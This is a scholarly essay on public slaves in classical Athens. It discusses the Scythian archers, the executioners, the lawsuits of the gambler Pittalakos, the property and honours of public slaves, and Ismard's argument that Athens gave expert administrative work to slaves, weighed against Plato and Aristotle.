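In all these cases, someone else decided what the archers should do. No source shows an archer choosing whom to arrest, looking for stolen goods, questioning witnesses or bringing a charge. The Eleven, the board in charge of the prison, certainly had public slaves with them. Historians often assume that archers helped the Eleven make arrests, but no text identifies these slaves as archers. The classicist Edith Hall compares the archers' work in the Assembly to that of nightclub bouncers, and "bouncers" describes them better than "police" does.

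### The archer as a joke

Aristophanes portrays the archers as incompetent. In *Lysistrata*, one gazes around as if looking for a tavern. The commissioner sends them forward one after another, and each retreats when a woman threatens him. Tavares de Faria (2025), in *O Cita em Aristófanes*, points out that the scene reverses the usual roles of the sexes, with armed men cowering before old women.

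The archer in *Thesmophoriazusae* has a speaking part. He gets the genders and endings of Greek words wrong and cannot pronounce the aspirated consonants. Euripides tries to rescue the archer's prisoner, who is his relative, by acting out a scene from his own tragedy *Andromeda*, in which Perseus frees a princess chained to a rock. The archer sees only an old man tied to a plank, and lifts the prisoner's dress to prove he is a man. Euripides concludes that clever new ideas are wasted on a barbarian. He then brings in a dancing girl, and the two Athenians escape while the archer is with her.

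Tavares de Faria describes the archer character as a cross between two stock comic types, the foreigner and the slave. The audience had another reason to laugh at him because he was an archer. Pritchard collects passages from tragedy and comedy in which characters treat the bow as a coward's weapon, because an archer could kill from a distance and run away when the enemy came close. The Athenians admired infantrymen who stood their ground.

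These scenes are better evidence for what the archers did than for how well they did it. A joke about an archer who fails to arrest a woman depends on the audience knowing that archers made arrests. But the plots needed the archers to fail, since *Lysistrata* would have ended if they had retaken the Acropolis. The broken Greek is exaggerated too. Many of the men the city bought must have spoken Greek badly at first, but a real learner would probably have made more consistent mistakes than the archer does.

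### Citizens or magistrates?

Historians disagree about how much of the policing in Athens was official. In *Policing Athens* (1994), Virginia Hunter argued that citizens did most of it. Victims, relatives and neighbours stopped fights and caught thieves, and private citizens brought the prosecutions. Moshe Berent went further and called the Greek city a "stateless political community", because no public body controlled the use of force.

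Harris, in *Who Enforced the Law in Classical Athens?*, replies that magistrates had the main responsibility for enforcing the law. He begins with Hunter's examples, one of which comes from a speech by Lysias about two men who wanted the same boy, Theodotus. Their quarrel became a street brawl that left everyone with head wounds. Harris objects that nobody in the brawl was enforcing the law, since nobody arrested anyone or called an official. In two more of her examples, a man seizes someone he claims as his slave. Her last example is the quarrel over ship's equipment in the speech from the Demosthenic collection. The man who went to recover the equipment was an official, acted under a decree and took along an attendant from the magistrates.

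Harris then cites two decrees. One, from 320 BCE, let the market officials make people clear up what they had dumped in the main streets, and set a penalty of fifty lashes for slaves. It gave private citizens no part in enforcement. The other, from 352/1, listed the officials who were to look after a piece of sacred land, more than eight hundred by Harris's count, and only then added "any other Athenian who wishes".

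Athenian law also restricted citizens' use of force. They could arrest thieves, enslavers and people who robbed others of their clothes, but only when the guilt was obvious. A man who caught another with a woman of his household could hold him until he agreed to pay compensation, but the captor risked prosecution for wrongful imprisonment. In the 340s Demosthenes entered a private house and seized a man named Antiphon, whom he accused of spying for Macedon. The Assembly let Antiphon go because Demosthenes had entered the house without a decree. The Council of the Areopagus then investigated and arrested Antiphon again, and he confessed under torture and was executed.

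Magistrates could also punish people without archers, by fining them. A man who failed to pay lost his political rights until he did. Harris cites Pyrrhus, who came from an old and distinguished family. The Athenians executed him for sitting on a jury while he owed money to the treasury.

Harris is right that Athens did not leave lawful force to private citizens. But laws are much weaker evidence of how often officials acted than of who had the authority to act. No official appeared at the brawl over Theodotus, although several men were fighting in the street. Harris accepts that magistrates often acted on information from private people, as police do today. Most cases probably began with the victim finding a magistrate, who could then use his attendants to resolve them. Three hundred archers, many of them busy with public meetings, could not have watched over all of Attica, the city's territory.

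Hunter discussed the archers, but Harris thinks she underrated them. In his view, Athens lacked a separate police force because its magistrates did the policing themselves, accompanied by slaves. An official inspecting a market might have had to detain a man as well as fine him, and could do so because he had a slave with him.

### Foreign slaves with power over citizens

No ancient author explains why Athens gave this work to slaves. Ismard argues that the Athenians never considered giving one group of citizens a monopoly on violence. They had reason to be wary of doing so, because in the sixth century Peisistratus had persuaded the Assembly to vote him a bodyguard of citizens armed with clubs, and had used it to seize the Acropolis and make himself tyrant.

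Slaves from abroad must have looked safer. They had no relatives in the city and could not vote, and since they could not hold office, no politician could win them over by promising them a magistracy. Each tribe's councillors presided and commanded the archers for about five weeks, so nobody controlled the archers for long. This rotation may have mattered as much as the archers' status as slaves, since armed slaves seized power in some other states.

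Sanchez Sanz says in *Ni ciudadanos, ni siquiera helenos* that Greek cities gave public slaves two kinds of work: tasks that earned a citizen little respect, and skilled tasks that might have let him accumulate power. Guarding a man tied to a plank is clearly the first kind. The archers partly fit the second kind as well, because a citizen who led 300 armed men would have had plenty of power, even without any special skill.

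It is harder to say how citizens felt about it. Hall argued that ordinary Athenians resented being handled by slaves, and the historian Douglas MacDowell disagreed. Slaves were normally the ones who suffered physical force, so a slave dragging a citizen out of the Assembly must have looked strange. Being dragged out by another citizen might have been a worse insult, though. A man could start a feud or a lawsuit with a fellow citizen who had manhandled him, but there was little honour in quarrelling with a slave who was following orders. This is a guess, but it would help explain why the arrangement lasted at least two generations.

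### The end of the corps

The last mention of the archers is in *Assemblywomen*, Aristophanes' comedy of the late 390s. By the middle of the fourth century, unarmed citizens were keeping order in the Assembly. Most historians conclude that Athens had given up the archers by the early 370s, probably because they cost too much. Many choose 378/7 because officials called the conveners of the People, who seem to have helped keep order in the Assembly, first appear in that year. Jean-Christophe Couvenhes dates the end to the late fifth century, which is hard to reconcile with *Assemblywomen*.

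Ismard and Hunter are more cautious, because such comedies end at about the same time. Ismard adds that a speech from about 325 may refer to the archers. It describes the Areopagus meeting behind a rope while an attendant orders everyone else to leave. But the attendant could have been anyone, and the speaker does not mention a bow or a whip.

The use of citizens to keep order in the Assembly is stronger evidence, because the archers had then lost their best-known job. But the city cannot have stopped using slaves to apply force altogether. Nikophon's law of 375/4 and the decree about the streets both required floggings, and the magistrates are unlikely to have carried these out themselves. The city could have disbanded the corps while individual boards kept a few strong attendants.

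### The whip-bearers of the Thirty

According to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, the oligarchs known as the Thirty kept the city under their control in 404/3 by choosing ten men to govern Piraeus, eleven to guard the prison and three hundred attendants with whips.

Ismard describes the Thirty's whip-bearers as slaves and a variant of the archers. Their whips and their number both support him. But the treatise calls them only *hypēretai* (attendants), so they may have been free men, and the Thirty did have citizens willing to use violence for them. The historian Xenophon describes young men who came to a Council meeting with daggers under their arms to support Critias, the most extreme of the Thirty. Historians have not settled the whip-bearers' status, and we don't know whether the Thirty took over the existing archers or recruited new men.

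Xenophon also describes how the regime used the Eleven. At that meeting Critias had his colleague Theramenes condemned to death, and Theramenes jumped on to an altar for protection. The Eleven came in with their attendants, pulled him off and took him through the Agora while he shouted about what was being done to him. He died by drinking hemlock.

If those attendants were public slaves, as historians generally think, their status did not protect the citizens from an oligarchy, because they took orders from the Eleven, a board the Thirty had filled with their own men. The Thirty depended on a Spartan garrison, not on slaves, to stay in power, and they fell within about a year when exiled democrats fought their way back.

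### The Eleven and their prison

Under the democracy the Athenians chose the Eleven by lot. The prison was probably the small building archaeologists found southwest of the Agora. The board also helped magistrates use force outside the prison. When Androtion was collecting unpaid taxes, the Assembly voted to send the Eleven with him. His opponent told the jurors that men had climbed over roofs and hidden under beds to avoid being dragged to prison. Harris calls this account lurid but accepts that the vote took place.

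Ismard says that public slaves guarded the prisoners, citing two dialogues by Plato about the last days of Socrates, who died in the prison in 399 BCE. In the *Crito*, the guard lets Socrates' friend Crito in before dawn. Crito explains that the guard knows him from his many visits and owes him a favour, which sounds like a tip. Crito has also arranged an escape, and says that the people who would carry it out do not want much money, but Socrates refuses to go. Crito evidently did not expect leaving the prison to be difficult, though he does not say that the guard was part of the plan.

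In the *Phaedo*, an attendant of the Eleven comes at sunset to tell Socrates that it is time to drink the poison. He says that other prisoners curse him when he passes on this order from the magistrates, but that Socrates is the noblest and gentlest man who has ever come to the prison. Then he bursts into tears. Socrates tells his friends that the man has often come to talk with him.

A different man prepares the hemlock. Earlier in the day he sent a warning that Socrates should talk less, because people who get heated sometimes need two or three doses. When he brings the cup, he tells Socrates to walk about until his legs feel heavy and then lie down. Afterwards he presses Socrates' foot and asks whether he can feel it. He had clearly done this many times, while the Eleven served for only a year and may have seen only a few executions.

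Plato wrote to defend Socrates, so he is not a neutral witness, and the narrator of his *Phaedo* says that Plato was ill on the day Socrates died. Plato also does not say that any of these men was a slave, and he calls the messenger only a *hypēretēs*. Ismard's view is still likely, because both Aeschines and Plutarch, in his life of Phocion, call the executioner a *dēmosios*.

In 318 BCE the Assembly condemned the Athenian general Phocion, then in his eighties, and several of his friends for treason. According to Plutarch, the hemlock ran out after the others had drunk it, and the *dēmosios* refused to grind more unless somebody gave him twelve drachmas, the price of a dose. Phocion asked whether a man could not even die in Athens without paying for it, and told a friend to pay the *dēmosios*.

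Twelve drachmas was about two weeks' pay for a member of the Council. The man may have been extorting money, or he may have been recovering his costs, since Plutarch's wording suggests that he bought the hemlock himself. Plutarch wrote about four hundred years later and was fond of memorable last words, so the exchange may be invented. If it is true, a slave delayed an execution that the Assembly had ordered, and nobody present forced him to continue without the money.

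### Execution and pollution

The Greeks believed that killing could bring *miasma*, a religious pollution that might spread from the killer to the whole community. Ismard says there is "little doubt" that this is why Athens used a slave as executioner. In his view, the slave's low status protected the city, because a killing by a slave could not harm the community as a killing by a free man would have.

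Public slaves also removed corpses, another source of pollution, from the streets, which is consistent with this explanation. But Ismard cites no ancient author who gives pollution as the reason for using a slave, and two of the stories about the prison count against his explanation.

Socrates spent about a month in prison because his trial took place just after the Athenians had begun preparing a sacred ship for its yearly voyage to Delos. Plato explains in the *Phaedo* that the city had to stay pure, and so could not execute anyone, until the ship returned. Phocion died on the day of a procession in honour of Zeus. Plutarch says that some of the horsemen took off their garlands as they passed the prison, and that decent people thought it impious to pollute the city with a public killing during a festival. In both stories an execution affects the city's purity even though an attendant carries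 it out, so using a slave did not remove the pollution, at least as Plato and Plutarch understood it.

Athenian ideas about ownership create another difficulty. A private owner was responsible for what his slave did, and the citizens owned the executioner. It is not obvious why they should have had nothing to do with a killing that they had voted for and their own slave had carried out.

Ismard's theory works better in a weaker form. Using a slave as executioner meant that no individual citizen had to kill the prisoner and then go home and join in his family's sacrifices. Hemlock would have had a similar advantage, since the prisoner lifted the cup himself. A simpler explanation is that the work was horrible and few citizens would have taken it.

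### Pliny's question to Trajan

Greek cities commonly used public slaves as jailers, and they continued to do so under Roman rule. In about 110 CE the emperor Trajan sent Pliny the Younger to govern Bithynia and Pontus, a province in what is now northern Turkey. Pliny found public slaves guarding the prisoners and wrote to ask Trajan whether he should replace them with soldiers. He feared that the slaves were not reliable enough, but guard duty would tie up many soldiers. For the time being he had put a few soldiers alongside the slaves, though he saw a risk that each group might become careless and count on blaming the other.

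Trajan told Pliny to keep to the custom of the province and leave the prisoners to the public slaves. He agreed that a mixed guard of soldiers and slaves would make both groups careless, and he wanted as few soldiers as possible away from their units. He wrote that whether the slaves did the job faithfully depended on how strict and careful Pliny was.

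## Pittalakos and the legal position of public slaves

The fullest surviving account of an Athenian public slave's private life is about Pittalakos, a rich gambler, and comes from Aeschines' speech *Against Timarchus*. In 346/5 BCE the politician Timarchus was about to prosecute Aeschines over the embassy to Philip of Macedon. Aeschines took him to court first, under a law that barred men who had prostituted themselves from speaking in the Assembly. He went through the men who had supposedly kept Timarchus, including Pittalakos. Aeschines won, and Timarchus had to leave politics.

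### The attack and the lawsuits

Nick Fisher, in his commentary on *Against Timarchos* (2001), dates the affair to about 361/0. According to Aeschines, Pittalakos had plenty of money and spent his time at a gambling house where men played dice and held cockfights. He met Timarchus there, took him into his own house and paid for his pleasures.

Then a politician named Hegesander came back from the Hellespont, where he had been treasurer to a general. He brought back at least 8,000 drachmas, and Aeschines implies that he had taken advantage of the general to get the money. Hegesander went to gamble at Pittalakos' house, saw Timarchus and asked Pittalakos to hand him over. Pittalakos refused, but Timarchus was happy to go. Pittalakos, jealous and angry about the money he had spent on Timarchus, kept turning up at Hegesander's house until he became a nuisance.

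One night Hegesander, Timarchus and some friends got drunk and broke into the house where Pittalakos lived. They threw his dice and gaming equipment into the street and killed his quails and fighting cocks. Then they tied him to a pillar and whipped him for so long that the neighbours heard the uproar.

The next day Pittalakos went to the Agora without his cloak, probably to show the marks of the whip, and sat at the altar of the Mother of the Gods. The altar stood in front of the Metroon, where other public slaves kept the archive. A crowd gathered, and the Assembly was about to meet. Hegesander and Timarchus hurried over and told him the whole thing had been a drunken joke. Timarchus touched his chin and promised to do anything he wanted. Pittalakos left the altar, and after that they ignored him.

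Pittalakos sued each of them. When the case was about to come to trial, Hegesander claimed that Pittalakos was his slave and tried to take possession of him. A citizen named Glaucon stepped in and used a procedure called "taking away to freedom". Anyone who used it had to provide sureties that the disputed person would appear later, and had to pay a penalty if proved wrong.

More lawsuits followed, and the two sides agreed to let Diopeithes arbitrate. He may have been the general Diopeithes whom Demosthenes defended in 341. He came from Hegesander's deme, and Aeschines hints that he had once been Hegesander's lover. Diopeithes kept putting off his decision. By then Hegesander and his brother had become prominent speakers in the Assembly, and Pittalakos gave up.

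### Aeschines as a witness

Aeschines told this story to disgrace Timarchus and to discredit Hegesander and his brother, who were going to speak for the defence. Fisher notices that Aeschines first presents Pittalakos as a slave whose desires are too shameful to describe, which makes Timarchus look degraded. Once Hegesander enters the story, Aeschines presents Pittalakos as a victim whom the jurors should pity.

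Aeschines misleadingly describes Timarchus as a youth. Timarchus sat on the Council in 361/0, so he was at least thirty. Fisher suspects that a gambling dispute was an important part of the quarrel. If so, Aeschines may have partly invented the jealousy.

Aeschines called Glaucon as a witness, so he probably did not make up the whole affair. But Glaucon's statement in the manuscripts is a later forgery, put together mostly from the speech. It says that Pittalakos reached a settlement with Hegesander, whereas Aeschines says only that he gave up.

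### Slave or freedman

Aeschines repeatedly calls Pittalakos a slave of the city, but he never says what work Pittalakos did for it. Fisher thinks Pittalakos was probably a freedman by the time of the attack. If he was still a slave, his wealth and legal rights were surprising. Glaucon's action also suits a freedman better, because Glaucon asserted that Pittalakos was free, not that he belonged to the city.

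David Lewis and Mirko Canevaro also think Pittalakos was a freedman whom Aeschines, out of hostility, still called a slave. Edward Cohen, in *Slaves Telling Tales at Athens*, replies that Aeschines was not hostile to Pittalakos. He adds that the beating would have sounded worse if the victim had been free, so Aeschines would have had no reason to call a free man a slave.

Cohen's reply fits only the second half of the story. In the first half, a slave was a more shocking lover for Timarchus than a freedman. Aeschines calls Pittalakos the city's slave again when Hegesander claims him, but he could hardly have changed his description a few minutes after giving it.

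The whipping does not settle whether Pittalakos was a slave, although an Athenian might whip his own slave as punishment. Fisher compares a case from a speech by Lysias in which Archippus went to another man's house for a drink, and his host tied him to a pillar and whipped him. Archippus was a free man, and his host treated him like a slave to insult him.

Sara Forsdyke, in *Slave Agency and Citizenship in Classical Athens*, describes a class of partly freed people who still owed services to their former masters, and she has suggested that Pittalakos was one of them. According to a note in the Loeb translation of the speech, his "freedom" means only the comparative freedom of a public slave, as opposed to slavery under Hegesander. That would be an odd meaning in a procedure for establishing that someone was free. Fisher is probably right, but without Glaucon's action the evidence would not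 favour his view.

Cohen thinks Pittalakos' real status is impossible to determine and does not matter much. Aeschines had to persuade several hundred jurors, so he would not have based his story on something they thought absurd. They must therefore have believed that a public slave could be rich, keep a citizen in his house and, in some circumstances, sue. This is a sensible way to read a dishonest speech, but it is more convincing on the money and the house than on the lawsuit, because Aeschines does not explain how Pittalakos sued.

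### Suing without a master

According to Syed's *The Ghost of Slavery* (2023), Virginia Hunter argued in 2006 that Pittalakos was a public slave who brought the suit himself. She had earlier treated him as a freedman in *Policing Athens*. Deborah Kamen thinks that someone else probably sued on his behalf. Aeschines says only that Pittalakos "brings a suit", which a speaker in a hurry could have said in either case.

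Cohen complains that historians who deny that Pittalakos was a slave argue in a circle. They assume that slaves could not sue, so they conclude that a man who sued was not a slave. The complaint is fair, but Cohen has no clear example of a slave suing in his own name.

The kind of suit Pittalakos brought also matters. Earlier in the speech, Aeschines cites a law against *hybris*, or outrage, which covered attacks on slaves as well as free people. He tells the jurors that the lawgiver was not concerned about slaves and included them only to keep citizens well away from outraging free men. The whipping could have counted as outrage even if Pittalakos was a slave. But Fisher points out that apparently neither a slave nor a freedman could bring this charge himself. Pittalakos probably brought a private suit for battery or damage instead.

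The master of an ordinary slave went to court for him, but Pittalakos had to find Glaucon for himself. The Loeb note suggests that he would have needed a citizen as his protector, or *prostatēs*. Any citizen could have prosecuted Hegesander for outrage, and many had heard the beating or seen Pittalakos at the altar. Aeschines mentions no citizen who did so, and no magistrate who told Hegesander to leave the city's slave alone. If Pittalakos was still a public slave, he belonged to thousands of citizens, none of whom had much reason to protect him.

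It is even less clear whether anyone could sue a public slave. The victim of a private slave could demand payment from the owner, but the city owned the public slaves. The known laws let officials flog public slaves for misconduct, but flogging did not compensate the people the slaves had harmed.

### Property, households and families

Public slaves' property may have been safer than that of private slaves. When the city confiscated Adeimantus' estate, it took his slave's possessions as well. In Ismard's view, as Hunt summarises it, public slaves had stronger property rights because no individual master had a claim on their belongings. A public slave did not have to fear that his owner would die, go bankrupt or take his savings. The Athenians could presumably have voted to take a public slave's savings, but no source mentions such a vote.

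Pittalakos could hardly have paid for Timarchus' pleasures out of the few obols a day that public slaves seem to have earned. His money probably came from gambling. Fisher suggests he could have run the business alongside his work for the city or taken it up after he gained his freedom. Syed assumes he rented his house, since he was not a citizen, but Aeschines says only that he was living there.

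The inscription IG II² 1570 is better evidence that public slaves owned property because it does not depend on a hostile speaker. It is part of a series of records about freed slaves, and one entry names a public slave as the prosecutor of Krateria, a woman he had freed. This was apparently the kind of suit that former owners brought against freed slaves who neglected their obligations. Rachel Zelnick-Abramovitz, reviewing Kamen's *Status in Classical Athens*, objects that a slave could not have filed it. Kamen suggests that someone else prosecuted Krateria for him. Even if Kamen is right, the entry suggests that a public slave had owned a slave and freed her.

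Some private slaves also lived apart from their masters, so a public slave with his own house would not have surprised anyone. Demosthenes mentions people "living apart", and Kamen has traced the debate over who they were. In his dictionary, Harpocration took them for freed slaves who lived apart from their former masters. A Byzantine dictionary adds that the phrase could also mean slaves who lived apart from their masters.

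The evidence for public slaves' families is weak. On Athenian-controlled Delos in the second century BCE, inscriptions listed public slaves with a second name in the genitive, the Greek case that means "of". Ismard takes these as the names of the slaves' fathers, which would mean that the authorities recognised that the slaves had families. Hunt calls this view controversial, and Greeks also used the genitive for an owner's name. At Athens, the two men named Demetrius who worked at the shrine of Asclepius were probably father and son, but nothing suggests that Athenian law treated them as a family. It is unclear what claim a public slave's children had to his property.

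### Seats and honours

The Athenians rewarded some public slaves openly. Ismard infers that some had theatre seats from an inscription (IG I³ 1390) about the Council's "attendants", whom he takes to be public slaves. He is probably right, given how many slaves worked for the Council, and if so, these attendants had better seats than most citizens.

According to Ismard, the inscriptions honouring the Council's slaves named them alongside the presiding councillors, and from 281/0 divided them by tribe. The slaves could not belong to a tribe as citizens did, so the division may reflect which group of councillors each slave served.

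The Athenians also honoured individual public slaves. Graham Oliver has studied a decree of 302/1 for one such slave (IG II² 502), and in another inscription a garrison thanks the slave who obtained its grain. These men received public praise that remained on display for years. But Hunt notes that public slaves did not receive crowns or statues, which cities gave to their citizens and to foreign benefactors. Most of the evidence for honours also concerns slaves who worked closely with the Council, so we cannot assume that a street sweeper could expect such honours.

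### How privileged they were

Kamen divides the people of Athens into ten groups, from ordinary slaves up to full male citizens, and places "privileged chattel slaves" second from the bottom. Zelnick-Abramovitz doubts that they were a separate group. She argues that they had the same legal rights as other slaves, and that their better position depended on their owners' goodwill.

Her objection is stronger for private slaves, such as those who ran banks for their masters. A public slave had no single master who could change his mind and take everything back. Ismard treats public and private slaves as distinct classes within what he calls a "kaleidoscope of statuses", but he rejects the idea that slaves could easily rise in Athenian society.

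"Privileged" accurately describes the public slaves in the Council house and on the building sites at Eleusis, who had regular pay and respected work. It may also describe Pittalakos, if he was still a slave when he made his money. There is no reason to apply it to the men who hauled stone or removed bodies from the street, and they may have been the majority.

Even the most respected public slaves were subject to violence. A coin tester who left his seat faced fifty lashes, and Cohen notes that officials could have public slaves tortured for evidence. Ismard regards this as proof that they remained slaves, whatever privileges the city allowed them.

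As far as we know, they also had little prospect of freedom. If Pittalakos was a freedman, Aeschines does not explain who freed him or how. We have only his accuser's word that Nicomachus rose from a slave family to citizenship. The Assembly or the Council presumably had to approve the release of a public slave, but neither story mentions a vote.

Even as a free man, Pittalakos would not have been the equal of a poor citizen. A citizen was listed in his deme, and his fellow demesmen could testify for him if anyone claimed him as a slave. He could prosecute a man who outraged him, sit on a jury and draw lots for office. Aeschines tells the jurors that the lawgiver welcomed even men who worked at a trade to the speaker's platform. Pittalakos could not take part in the Assembly, and when he sat at the altar he had to hope that some of the citizens on their way there would stop and listen to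 him.

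## Why a democracy gave expert work to slaves

Public slaves did such varied work that an explanation that fits the coin tester may not fit the archer. The table compares the main posts and adds free under-secretaries and Nicomachus for contrast. It omits Pittalakos because Aeschines never says what he did for the city.

| Post | Skill needed | Supervisor | Known penalty | Length of service | Power over citizens |
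|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive slave | Reading, writing, finding documents | Prytany secretary | None recorded at Athens | Unknown | Could produce a record or fail to find it |
| Coin tester | Judging silver | Conveners of the People, in the city | Fifty lashes | Unknown | Could cut up a citizen's coin, or oblige a seller to take one |
| Accountant | Writing, bookkeeping | The magistrates he worked with | None recorded | Two magistrates' terms in one case, perhaps seventeen years in another | Kept figures that might count against a magistrate |
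| Keeper of weights, about 120 BCE | Looking after and copying the standards | Presiding councillors and other officials | Flogging | Limited, but of unknown length | Kept the standards that traders had to use |
| Court attendant | Little | Archons and other magistrates | None recorded | Unknown | None of his own |
| Scythian archer | Mainly strength | Presiding councillors and other magistrates | None recorded | Unknown | Removed or tied up citizens on orders |
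| Jailer or executioner | Some knowledge of hemlock | The Eleven | None recorded | Unknown | Guarded or killed citizens on orders |
| Road worker or haulier | None | Road commissioners or building officials | None recorded | Unknown | None |
| Free under-secretary | Writing | A board of magistrates | None recorded | Once only with each magistracy | Little |
| Nicomachus, a citizen | Knowledge of the laws | The Assembly | Audit and trial | Ten years, in two terms | Helped settle which laws the city published |

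The columns for length of service and penalties have the most gaps, yet two of the most common explanations for giving expert work to slaves are that they stayed in their posts and that officials could flog them.

### Staff who stayed when magistrates left

According to Demont, the traditional view is that public slavery grew along with democracy, because annual offices made it hard to carry business over from year to year. Ismard explains that when a few families held all the offices, they could also pass on their experience, but once ordinary men drew lots for most posts and soon left them, the city needed staff who stayed on. Jones (2018), in *Paulin Ismard. Democracy’s Slaves*, calls the result "a sort of permanent bureaucracy of civil servants".

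This explanation fits the accountants best. A new dockyard magistrate needed Opsigonos because Opsigonos had been there the year before. It may also fit the archive, if the slaves there stayed from year to year. It does not explain why the road workers and archers were slaves. A magistrate who wanted a man dragged out of the Assembly needed strong attendants, but not necessarily the same ones as his predecessor.

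A city could also get continuity by appointing a free man for life. In the late sixth century BCE, a Cretan town appointed Spensithius as its public scribe and archivist for life. He got a salary, exclusive rights to the work and special guarantees of protection. According to Green's essay in the London Review of Books, Ismard thinks a slave probably held the post. But a contract with these terms looks more like a bargain with a free man, since a town would not need to bargain with a scribe it owned. Demont notes that the surviving contracts of this kind come from cities that were not democracies.

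Slaves, unlike free specialists, could not leave for a better offer. Herodotus describes a doctor from Croton in southern Italy whose annual salary rose from one talent to two within four years as he moved between employers, including Athens, then under a tyranny. Ismard similarly says that slavery let cities keep the kind of specialist who had once travelled around selling his skills. This practical advantage was greatest for scarce skills such as coin testing, and an oligarchy would have valued it as much as a democracy.

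### Ismard's argument about experts and the state

Ismard thinks the Athenians chose slaves in order to keep expert knowledge out of politics, because they saw it as a threat to democracy. The coin tester is his best example. The city depended on the tester's skill, but no citizen could use it to claim authority, because the man who had it was a slave.

His second argument is about the state, which the sociologist Max Weber defined partly by the administrative staff who enforce its claim to be the only legitimate user of force. Athenian citizens liked to think that they governed themselves directly. A permanent staff of citizens would have been a separate body with power over the rest.

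Here Ismard borrows from Pierre Clastres, a French anthropologist who wrote about the Tupi-Guarani peoples of South America. Clastres saw the state as a structure that stands apart from society and divides it into people who command and people who obey, while claiming to unite it. He argued that societies without a state worked constantly to prevent one from forming, by keeping any group within the community from becoming independent of the rest. A Tupi-Guarani chief represented the unity of his people but had no real power to command them.

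Ismard sees Greek public slavery as another way of preventing a separate state. Somebody had to keep the accounts and the archive, and whoever did so for years gained knowledge and some power. By giving these jobs to slaves, the citizens attached a slave's low status to the jobs. As a slave, the man who knew the records best could not speak in the Assembly or stand for office. Ismard adds that the arrangement helped citizens overlook how much their democracy depended on administrators.

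Clastres would not have welcomed the comparison, because he blamed the Greeks for the idea that politics means rulers commanding subjects. Ismard answers that Clastres was thinking of Plato's philosophy, and that in real Greek cities citizens took turns ruling and being ruled. The historian Nicole Loraux thought a specialist in Greece could feel "on familiar territory" among the peoples Clastres described.

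The practical half of this argument has some support. Public slaves worked for many different boards, and inscriptions usually show one slave doing a task alone. Ismard finds no sign that they shared responsibility for their work. Slaves who worked separately like this would have found it hard to act together against the citizens.

Ismard's claim that the city made its administrators "invisible" is much weaker. The Athenians carved slaves' names on public inscriptions and honoured some of them by decree. He could reasonably reply that people may see a man every day without regarding his work as political, but that is a different claim from invisibility.

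Green objects that Ismard credits practical politicians with abstract ideas they almost certainly did not have. The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because Clastres thought that a society could prevent a state from forming without anyone planning to, so Ismard's argument does not require that any Athenian politician designed the system. But a purpose that nobody stated is very hard to prove, and the ancient writers who come nearest to stating this one were philosophers rather than practical politicians.

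### Plato and Aristotle on service and rule

No surviving text explains why Athens used slaves as clerks. Plato and Aristotle do explain why a skilled administrator had no claim to govern, although their reasons vary between works.

In Plato's *Statesman* (*Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 8*, 1925), a visitor and a young namesake of the philosopher Socrates try to define the art of ruling by eliminating everything else a city needs. They first set aside seven kinds of property, from raw materials to food, and have some trouble deciding where coins and seals belong. Then they turn to slaves and servants, among whom the visitor expects to find people who claim the king's art for themselves.

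In Plato's *Statesman*, bought slaves and hired labourers make no claim to statesmanship. The visitor then asks about heralds and men who "become by long practice skilled as clerks" and perform other services for public offices. Young Socrates replies that they too are servants and do not rule. The visitor agrees that it would be "utterly absurd" to look for the true statesman in a servile position.

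Plato never says that these clerks are slaves, although Ismard connects them with public slaves. He deals with bought slaves a few lines earlier, and he puts the clerks alongside heralds, whom cities elected. He denies the clerks a claim to power because they carry out other people's decisions, as a free under-secretary also did. If many Greeks thought this way, Athens did not have to make its clerks slaves to stop them from claiming power.

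Plato is also a poor witness for democratic attitudes. He believed that ruling was a kind of expert knowledge, though not the kind a clerk has, and a little later in the dialogue he describes most of the people active in politics as charlatans.

In Plato's *Protagoras*, the title character, a travelling teacher, defends popular government. Socrates has observed that the Assembly will hear only specialists on technical questions such as shipbuilding, but will hear a smith, a shoemaker or a merchant, whether rich or poor, on matters of government. He concludes that the Athenians do not think political skill can be taught. Bonazzi (2022) interprets the assumption differently, saying that the Athenians treat everyone as an expert on political questions.

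Protagoras answers with a myth. The titan Prometheus steals technical skill and fire from the gods and gives them to human beings, who can then make houses and clothes. But they cannot live together without wronging one another, so their first cities break up and wild animals kill them. Zeus sends the god Hermes to bring them respect and justice. Hermes asks whether to give these to only a few people, as with medicine, where one doctor serves many patients, or to everyone. Zeus chooses everyone, because cities cannot exist if only a few people have a share. Protagoras concludes that the Athenians are right to take political advice from anybody.

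On this account, a coin tester's skill gives him no special right to govern, because governing depends on a sense of justice that all citizens share. According to Hunt, Ismard thinks Protagoras's myth justifies both including ordinary citizens and excluding public slaves, who had only technical knowledge. The myth does support including ordinary citizens, but the exclusion of slaves does not follow from it. Protagoras never mentions slaves, and in the myth Zeus gives justice to all human beings, which would include them.

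Protagoras does not reject political expertise either. As Demont points out, he thinks that some people are better at politics than others and that he can teach people to improve. He has just promised that his lessons will help a pupil gain the most influence in the city. The dialogue also shows technical experts speaking in the Assembly. Builders could advise on a building because of what they knew, and the citizens then decided.

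In the *Politics*, Aristotle asks which of a city's many posts count as offices. He excludes priests, heralds and ambassadors, even if they are elected. He also mentions menial posts, which cities give to slaves when they have the money. In his view, real officeholders deliberate, judge and, above all, give orders. Knowledge is not part of this definition. A slave who knew everything about the archive would still not hold an office, because he could not command anyone.

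The coin tester is hard to classify by this standard, because sellers had to obey his judgement but citizen officials enforced it. Aristotle says that the definition has little practical importance and that nobody has ever gone to court over it. Translators differ over whether his remark about money refers to rich people or rich cities, and Ismard takes it to mean cities. Either way, Aristotle treats the use of slaves as a matter of what people could afford and does not say that it protected democracy.

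### Citizens who were experts

Athens gave some citizens power partly because they were good at their work. It elected its generals, and Demont notes that it re-elected Pericles fourteen times in a row. He also names Eubulus and Lycurgus, who were known for managing public finance in the fourth century. According to Hunt, Ismard argues that under democratic ideology, expertise could not justify access even to elected office. This claim is too strong for the generals, since the Athenians elected them to get capable commanders.

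A more modest version of the claim holds up better. An experienced general's record might persuade the voters, but it gave him no right to the job. He had to win the vote again every year and could face trial if things went wrong. Financial experts had no right to their jobs either, and had to keep the support of the Assembly.

Hunt also objects that Pericles, in Thucydides' history, argues from the money and manpower available to Athens. Hunt thinks this comes close to the kind of knowledge that Ismard reserves for public slaves. Someone else may have done the counting, since a politician could use a total in a speech without being able to keep the accounts behind it. But this possibility also weakens Ismard's contrast, because it means that a slave's figures could reach the Assembly through a citizen and influence its decisions.

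Demont thinks that Ismard looks for expertise in the wrong place. Politicians governed by persuading the Assembly, so political expertise lay partly in public speaking. In his *Rhetoric*, Aristotle also expects a political speaker to know about finance, war and peace, defence, imports and exports, and legislation. Slaves could not address the Assembly, so a study of slaves leaves this expertise out.

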